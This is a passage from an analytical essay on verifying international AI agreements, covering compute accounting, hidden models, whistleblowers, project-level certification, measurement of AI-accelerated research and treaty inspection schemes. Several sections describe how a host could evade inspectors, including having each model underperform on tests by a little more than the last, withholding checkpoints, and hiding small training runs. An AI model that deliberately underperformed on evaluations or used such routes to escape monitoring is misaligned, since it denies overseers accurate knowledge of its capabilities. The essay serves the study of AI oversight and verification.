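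Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge of a datacentre do not directly prevent secret computation and only make it hard to get the results out. Taps on the links between chips would reveal more, but the working draft says those links carry so much data during training that inspectors would probably have to sample the light itself. The scheme also depends on guards or cameras to stop anyone from carrying out a drive.

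Checks would also produce false alarms, since a mismatch could come from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, as well as from cheating. If honest equipment failed one check in a million, 10,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every 100 days. If inspectors dismissed these alarms, a host could pass off cheating as an error, but treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The working draft proposes that both sides measure the usual error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

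It also argues that the checks need not be perfect, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being caught even once. Cheating does not pay when

$$qK > G$$

where $q$ is the chance of detection, $K$ the cost of being caught and $G$ the expected gain. For an ordinary agreement a modest $q$ may be enough. But if a state believes that a secret model would give it a lasting advantage over its rivals, $G$ is enormous, and deterrence requires either near-certain detection or a very severe response.

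The scheme is at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The sealed room would take more work, since it has to run large models quickly on hardware that neither side fully trusts. The draft's fallback is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical demonstration that a particular model produced a particular answer, which reveals nothing else about the model's weights. For a small model with 13 billion weights, one chip can make a proof in about 13 minutes, and 100 chips could make about 11,000 a day. The draft extrapolates that a proof for a model a hundred times larger would take ten times as much computation.

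### Correct declarations and complete ones

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they would only show that the host had told the truth about the models and chips it declared. In nuclear inspections, a declaration has to be *correct*, meaning that what it lists is accurate, and *complete*, meaning that it leaves nothing out. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years, but found out about a large secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

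*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear inspectors' framework to AI. To confirm that a declaration is correct, inspectors check that the host did the computing it declared and that the resulting models have the required properties. To confirm that it is complete, they must rule out both secret use of the chips they know about and the existence of chips they don't know about.

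A host that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues conclude that the system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 99 percent chance of catching a swapped model but only a 30 percent chance of finding a second model elsewhere, a rational cheater will build the second model, and 70 percent of such projects will get their certificates, however good the hashing is. The rival in the earlier example would tolerate only about 4 percent.

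Here are the methods with the feasibility ratings that Scher and Thiergart gave them in 2024:

| Method | Rating and time needed | Can it show that the host uses the tested model? | Can it reveal a stronger one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes in protected hardware | Medium, 1–4 years | Yes, on the machines it covers | No |
| Re-running parts of the training | Medium, 1–5 years | It shows how the host made the model | No |
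| Accounting for all chip use | Medium, under 1 year | No | Only on chips the inspectors know about |
| Interviews with staff | High, under 1 year | Possibly | If someone who knows gives it away |
| Whistleblower programmes | High, under 1 year | Possibly | If someone who knows comes forward |

AI developers routinely have stronger models than those they offer the public. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. Many had computer-checkable proofs, though OpenAI said the others could contain errors. Inspectors who tested only the company's public models that month would have missed the one that wrote the manuscripts. OpenAI also warned about Astra's hacking skills weeks before releasing the model, and Anthropic's partners were using a stronger version of Claude Mythos Preview than the one in AISI's April report.

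None of these companies was hiding a model from inspectors, and OpenAI was advertising its own. But rivals know about the mathematics model because OpenAI chose to publish its results. A state could use such a model in the same way and publish nothing. Ordinary commercial practice would also complicate an agreement, because a developer always has an unfinished model that may soon overtake its declared ones. A certificate for a project would have to cover internal checkpoints as well as products, and set a deadline for the host to declare new models.

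### How much hidden computing is enough

Inspectors cannot search a country for a file that fits on a few drives, so proposals for finding secret models look for the chips that would train them. In *compute accounting*, the host lists the jobs its chips have done, the inspectors verify the list, and they subtract the total from what the chips could have done. A group of $N$ chips that each perform $r$ operations a second, and are productively busy for a fraction $u$ of the time, will do the following amount of computing in $t$ seconds:

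$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

A host with 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40 percent use, can perform about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations in a year (about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds). If the inspectors can account for 98 percent of these, the remaining 2 percent is about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, slightly more than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. The host could perform that many with 2,000 of its chips in a year, or with 24,000 in a month.

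GPT-4, released in 2023, would alarm nobody now, but a developer can now train a much better model with the same amount of computing. If, for illustration, methods have doubled in efficiency each year since 2022, four years of progress would make the hidden 2 percent as useful as $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations were in 2022. Baker and colleagues expect this problem to grow as chips become more plentiful and algorithms improve, and think that preventing a given capability indefinitely is probably not viable.

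It would also be hard to get the unexplained share down to 2 percent. If chips run at 40 percent utilisation, a 2 percent discrepancy is less than one percentage point of utilisation. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a host honestly declares as $10^{25}$ operations might have taken $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. Inspectors who couldn't tell repeated work from secret work would have to leave far more than 2 percent unexplained.

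Further training needs much less computation. The host can start from a copy of a declared checkpoint and improve it. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning has typically used less than 1 percent of the original training computation. For a model trained with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 1 percent is $2.5 \times 10^{23}$, or 0.02 percent of the datacentre's yearly total. Twenty chips could do that much in a year. Developers now use far more than this to post-train their best models, so a host would probably need more than 1 percent to produce a new generation. But 1 percent might be enough to add one dangerous skill to a model just under the threshold.

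Inspectors could limit what known chips can do instead of accounting for their past use. Large training runs need fast connections between thousands of chips, but running a finished model needs them only within small groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, and rate this as highly feasible within a year. The restriction would obstruct a large secret training run, at least until developers get better at training over slow connections. But a single group of 128 chips would run as fast as before and could finish the small job of further training in about eight weeks.

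Random checks could in principle reach the necessary precision. Inspectors would need about 15,000 clean checks to rule out a 0.02 percent share. But they could check only jobs that left a record in datacentres they knew about. Cankaya and colleagues describe undeclared computing resources as "fully outside of the scope" of their design, and the working draft says that keeping track of chips is more a political problem than a technical one.

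Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret datacentres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could register them at the source, count them on visits and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips sold before the registry began would be the weak point. A host might also rent chips in a third country that had not joined the agreement. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months. A secret GPT-4-sized run would be near the lower end of that range, and twenty chips would be far below it.

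### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

People are the best remaining source of evidence, because a project can hide its chips more easily than it can hide everything from its own staff. A whistleblower can also reveal things that inspectors couldn't learn from a hash, such as that the host's engineers had been using a second model.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each insider independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 63 percent with 200 insiders and about 10 percent with 20. Even 10 percent is optimistic, because a state would choose the 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, and think personnel-based methods are unlikely to catch small-scale use because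 few people need to take part.

Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting whistleblowers with guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that can survive state surveillance, and holding interviews on neutral ground. Interviewers could ask engineers separately which models they use every day and compare the answers with the declaration. That might catch a carelessly hidden project, since a large team would struggle to lie consistently. A small team could rehearse its answers, and its members might fear reprisals against their families at home if they told the truth.

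Intelligence agencies can look without the host's permission, which helps most when the host has refused access. They can use satellites to find large construction sites and power connections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of AI datacentre sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies in both cases, so even friendly companies' announcements are not a reliable guide. But satellite images don't show which model is running inside a building, and a cluster of 2,000 chips could probably fit inside an ordinary industrial site.

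Agencies could also infer a model's strength from its effects. Scher and Thiergart expect powerful AI to appear in economic data and military equipment once a state deploys it widely, but they say its use in AI research and cyber operations may be difficult to detect. Rivals fear these uses most, since a secret model that speeds up research could widen the lead for months before it produced anything visible.

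Combining the sources helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a hidden stronger model at 10 percent, and each source would reveal such a model half the time and never raise a false alarm. If one source finds nothing, the rival's estimate falls to about 5 percent. If three independent sources find nothing, it falls to about 1.4 percent, just below the 2 percent that the rival in the earlier example would accept. But the sources are not fully independent, because a host that confines its secret to a few loyal people and a few chips in one guarded building makes spies, interviewers and whistleblowers all less likely to discover it. If the three sources always succeeded or failed together, the rival's estimate would fall only to about 5 percent.

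## The model and the project that makes it

According to the fifth premise, if inspectors have tested every model the host owns and the strongest is below the threshold, the project is not a threat. Baker and colleagues leave this step outside their verification scheme. They write that even if inspectors can prove that a model scores below some line, governments still need a separate analysis of whether a rule requiring this addresses their concerns.

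Under MAIM, a rival worries mostly about the model the project will build next. *Model-level certification* describes one set of weights, while *project-level certification* would cover the whole project and what it could produce before the next inspection.

### What else a project has

| Part of the project | What inspectors could check | What they would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many there are and which jobs they run | How much each job adds to the next model |
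| Methods | Code and records of experiments | Whether a new method will work in a much larger run |
| Data | Training texts and practice tasks | Which skills the data will teach |
| Staff | Who works there and on what | Whose departure or arrival would matter |
| Automated researchers | How many AI agents do research, and which tasks they lead | How much they speed up the whole |

Chips both train the next model and run copies of the current one. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If they all worked around the clock, they would work as many hours a week as 126,000 people with 40-hour jobs. An agent may get much less done in an hour than a researcher, but a test of one copy would give the same score however many copies Anthropic ran.

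Better methods and data let a developer train a more capable model on the same chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that, for this reason, models trained with a given amount of computation become rapidly more capable over time. A new training method may be a few pages of code, and a model that the project trained before discovering the method contains no trace of it.

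Few people know how to run the whole process. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. His estimate is cited in the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. A state that hired twenty of these people would greatly improve its prospects of developing such a model, even if its certified model stayed the same.

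A project can also keep a model it has decided not to sell. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it reportedly kept the *base model*, the version that comes out of the first large training run, for further training. A rival watching only releases would have seen OpenAI hold back, even though OpenAI still had the starting point for its next model.

### Two projects with the same model

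Suppose two states have models with identical weights and a time horizon of 4 hours. The agreed threshold is 32 hours, as in the earlier example, so both states get the same certificate.

The first state has frozen its project. It has disbanded the research team and uses its chips only to run the model for customers. The second state has ten times as many chips, and copies of the model write its training code, propose experiments and run them overnight.

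Let $n$ be the number of doublings between the model and the threshold, $d$ the time a doubling takes at the general pace of the field, and $s$ the project's speed relative to that pace. The project will have a model at the threshold after

$$t = \frac{n\,d}{s}$$

Here $n$ is 3, and $d$ might be four months. A project that keeps up with the field ($s = 1$) reaches the threshold in 12 months. If the second project moves twice as fast, it gets there in six, so a 12-month certificate based on the general trend would be wrong for its last six months. The frozen project ($s = 0$) never trains a stronger model, although it could still improve the software around the one it has.

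The formula assumes a steady speed, but a project whose models do its research may speed up as they improve. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. The first three take about 10 months instead of the 12 they would take at a steady speed, a difference a rival might not notice. The next six take less than 8 months instead of 24.

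Nobody knows whether real projects will behave like this. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that under some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress into months, but researchers disagree widely. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments may take as long as before even if AI writes the code for them faster. Ten times the chips would therefore probably give much less than ten times the speed.

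A rival that worries about future models would tolerate the first project and might consider sabotaging the second. It would need an estimate of $s$ to tell them apart, because their test scores are identical.

### Measuring the pace

Some developers have started to estimate how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, suggests three measures: how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

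For the first, Anthropic went through internal work records, such as Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

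Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A host under inspection could also lower its figure by having staff describe their own part in each task more generously.

Even an accurate figure for the share of work AI does is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. If AI did its 26 percent instantly and the rest went on as before, the work would take 74 percent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. For the whole to go 1.9 times as fast, the 64 percent or so in which AI only collaborates would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. The share can also rise without any gain in speed if agents take on small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. OpenAI similarly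 warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with the growth in its own researchers' use of agents, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

Comparing successive models measures the pace more directly. Anthropic's threshold for this danger involves a doubling of the pace, and its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

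METR (2026) had already criticised the company's previous report in a May review, writing that readers could learn little about the overall risk from a survey of model use, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

The later investigation relied more on test scores. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own,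 but that development could accelerate further by default.

Staff estimated their own gains to be much higher. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. They may be exaggerating, or the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up may be limiting the overall pace. Inspectors who relied on interviews alone would have greatly overestimated that pace.

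The benchmark result is better evidence, but it would not settle a dispute over a threshold of two, because the interval includes values above and below it. METR's staff disagreed to some extent, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, even though the host cooperated and gave them data that outsiders rarely see.

Much of the speed-up was also invisible from outside. The Indian Express attributes it to unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration,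 and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A rival therefore can't safely rely on a forecast in place of the measurement.

A project's pace is a danger sign only in combination with its position, since a rival would have little reason to attack a fast project that is still years behind. In the formula, a large $s$ matters most when $n$ is small.

The Institute for Progress would set thresholds on a project's activities instead of its models, by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Fist and colleagues note that companies don't have to disclose most of the information this requires. Two American bills would require companies to report some of it to the government. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic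 risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. A rival would not see the confidential reports.

### What tests do in other proposals

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and post-training runs above $10^{23}$, rather than use tests to decide which projects are tolerable. A state that planned a training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would have to report it beforehand to a new International Superintelligence Agency and provide the training code and supervised access to the data. The agency could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the same limits on training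 runs, and estimate that two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, used four to five times more computation than the cap allows.

The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers testing in a separate article on reviews, Article XIII. The agency may test any declared model trained within the limits, and it uses the results to decide whether the treaty's thresholds need to change. Agency officials run the tests at the agency's facilities or in monitored datacentres. Other states may learn which tests took place and may get a summary of the results, but they can access the model only if its owner agrees.

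Under this scheme, a low score doesn't benefit the host because the caps apply anyway, and a high score can lead to tighter limits for everyone. A mistaken low score is therefore less damaging than it would be under a certificate. If inspectors underestimate a model, the cap stays too loose for a while, but no state gets permission to exceed it. States would still have some reason to make their models look weak, since a strong result could reduce the computing power they are allowed.

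The review is necessary because a fixed cap allows more capable models as training methods improve. If the computation needed for the same result halved each year, the agency would have to lower the cap from $10^{24}$ to about $1.25 \times 10^{23}$ within three years to hold capability steady. Tests of models trained close to the cap would show how fast methods were improving. To slow that improvement, the treaty also bans research that would improve training methods. The agency could interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research.

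The scheme deals with the fifth premise by restricting every project, so nobody has to predict which one will become dangerous. But states would have to accept far more under it than under inspections. The draft describes its numbers as guesses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

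Choussat and Khoja propose that inspectors monitor AI development directly. Besides the access to code, logs and chip records described earlier, their *whole-lab inspection* would let American and Chinese inspectors read communications at each other's companies and question staff. To stop AI from designing its own successors, inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they are research into better capabilities. Tests would play a smaller part, helping to enforce the limits on post-training.

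Of these proposals, whole-lab inspection would reveal the most to a rival about a project's speed. Choussat and Khoja argue that the loss of secrets would be modest, because states can already steal much of what AI companies know. That is plausible for methods that researchers carry from one company to another, but a host may see more risk in giving a rival's inspectors access to its offices and computer systems.

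They also expect that spotting unapproved training runs would be "largely trivial". Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much inspectors would have to watch. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases a week reach a person. Foreign inspectors would have to rely on the host's monitoring software or bring trusted AI of their own, and Choussat and Khoja suggest both. Large training runs would still be hard to hide, but small experiments in better training methods would be easier to miss or to pass off as permitted work. For example, Anthropic counted about 6 percent of its research computing in one July week as safety work, and inspectors who allowed safety training would have to decide which jobs qualified.

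METR's investigation suggests that how fast a project is moving is hard to judge, even with extensive access. Whole-lab inspection could avoid part of this problem, because checking whether a company has broken a rule, such as a limit on how long agents may work alone, is easier than estimating its speed. States would then need to agree on rules that slow a project down.

Scher and Thiergart sketch a third approach, in which an international body approves a safety case for how a project develops its models. The developer would describe its training process, the tests it would run during training, and the permitted uses, and inspectors would check that the project followed the plan. A safety case for using a model inside the company for AI research could differ from one for offering the same model to the public, so the two projects in the thought experiment would need different approvals.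 Scher and Thiergart think states could verify compliance if the right technologies existed, but say developers would still need to learn how to write safety cases that make the risk minimal.

### From declared sites to whole states

Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For the first two decades, inspectors mainly checked that the uranium and plutonium a state had declared was still where it should be. They weighed and sampled it, sealed containers and installed cameras. Even when a state's accounts were honest, inspectors could learn little from them about what else the state was doing, as Iraq's secret enrichment programme showed.

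In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. A state that accepts it also reports on uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium.

The agency now evaluates each state as a whole. Its analysts list the ways the state could obtain material for a weapon, from diverting reactor fuel to building a secret enrichment plant, and look for evidence of each step. They combine inspection results with satellite images, trade records and published research. If they find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities, the agency can draw what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that all nuclear material in the state remained in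 peaceful activities. It reviews that conclusion every year.

An AI inspectorate could copy the method by listing the routes from a host's present models to the threshold, such as a new large training run, intensive post-training, or months of automated research into better methods. For each route, it would determine what the project would need and whether the project already had it. The frozen project would lack most of these requirements, while the other would have nearly all of them.

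The analogy with nuclear safeguards holds best for chips, which a few companies make and inspectors can count. It is much weaker for models, because a host can copy a file of weights in minutes, which nobody can do with plutonium. The IAEA also has a benchmark of 8 kilograms for roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, but there is no comparable figure for dangerous AI. Its state-level conclusions depend on a fairly clear line between reactors and weapons, while the research that makes an AI better at writing software may also make it better at AI research or hacking.

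AI inspections would mainly target the leading powers. The IAEA's full inspections, by contrast, apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. Choussat and Khoja prefer to compare their proposal with the treaties under which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. Those treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive visits, but the inspectors were counting existing weapons and didn't have to judge how quickly a laboratory would invent new ones.

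The IAEA has also had more time. Japan's Additional Protocol came into force in December 1999, and the agency first drew the broader conclusion about the country in 2004. By the figures above, an AI project moving at the general pace of the field would go through about 12 doublings in four years.

### Testing every new model

The best defence of model-level certificates is that inspectors can issue more than one. Scher and Thiergart argue that in an international race, testing another country's models could build trust that everyone is keeping an agreement to move slowly. They call tests "a more direct measure of AI capabilities progress than compute thresholds". In one of their scenarios, China threatens war over an American system that could do nearly all remote work, and the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly.

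A project's gains from chips, methods, data, staff or automated researchers should eventually appear in its next model. If inspectors test every new model, they can track the project's progress without reading its code or interviewing its engineers, and testing also exposes fewer secrets. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled came largely from a series of benchmark scores.

A series also makes some errors less harmful. Suppose the inspectors' poor elicitation understates every model's horizon by the same factor $u$. For model $i$ with true horizon $h_i$, they record

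$$\log_2 \frac{h_i}{u} = \log_2 h_i - \log_2 u$$

A constant error lowers every point on the graph by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. Inspectors could underestimate how capable a project's models are and still be right about how fast they are improving. But the error may grow with each new model, as it does when tests keep a small fixed budget, and the project's progress would then look slower than it is.

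A trend takes time to establish. If each test has a standard error of $\sigma$ doublings, unrelated to the errors in the other tests, the standard error of the measured pace is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

where $t_i$ are the dates of the tests and $\bar{t}$ is their average. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 75 to 350 minutes, corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.57. Suppose horizons normally double every four months, a project suddenly starts to move twice as fast, and inspectors test a new model at the start and then every two months. After six months, the measured pace would differ from the normal one by about two standard errors, roughly the usual standard for ruling out chance. By then the project would have gone through three doublings and used up the whole margin between 4 and 32 hours.

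After a year of tests the difference would be more than four standard errors, but by then it would be too late. Using the same tasks each time would help, because some of the errors would repeat and cancel out. More frequent tests would help too, although a project might not have a new model every month.

The host also decides when to finish a model and present it for testing. A state that wanted to make its progress look slow could train two generations before declaring one, or have each model underperform by a little more than the last so that measured capabilities rose smoothly. Inspectors could reduce the problem of undeclared models by testing the project's strongest checkpoint on fixed dates, whether or not the host considers it finished. To address underperformance, they would need the training access described earlier at every test.

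Even an honest series of test scores shows only the speed that the project has already reached. If a host receives ten times as many chips, or hands most of its research to AI agents, the scores may not change until the next model is ready. States could require a host to report such changes within weeks and keep a few inspectors on site to check the number of chips and agents. If either number jumps, they could hold the next test earlier.
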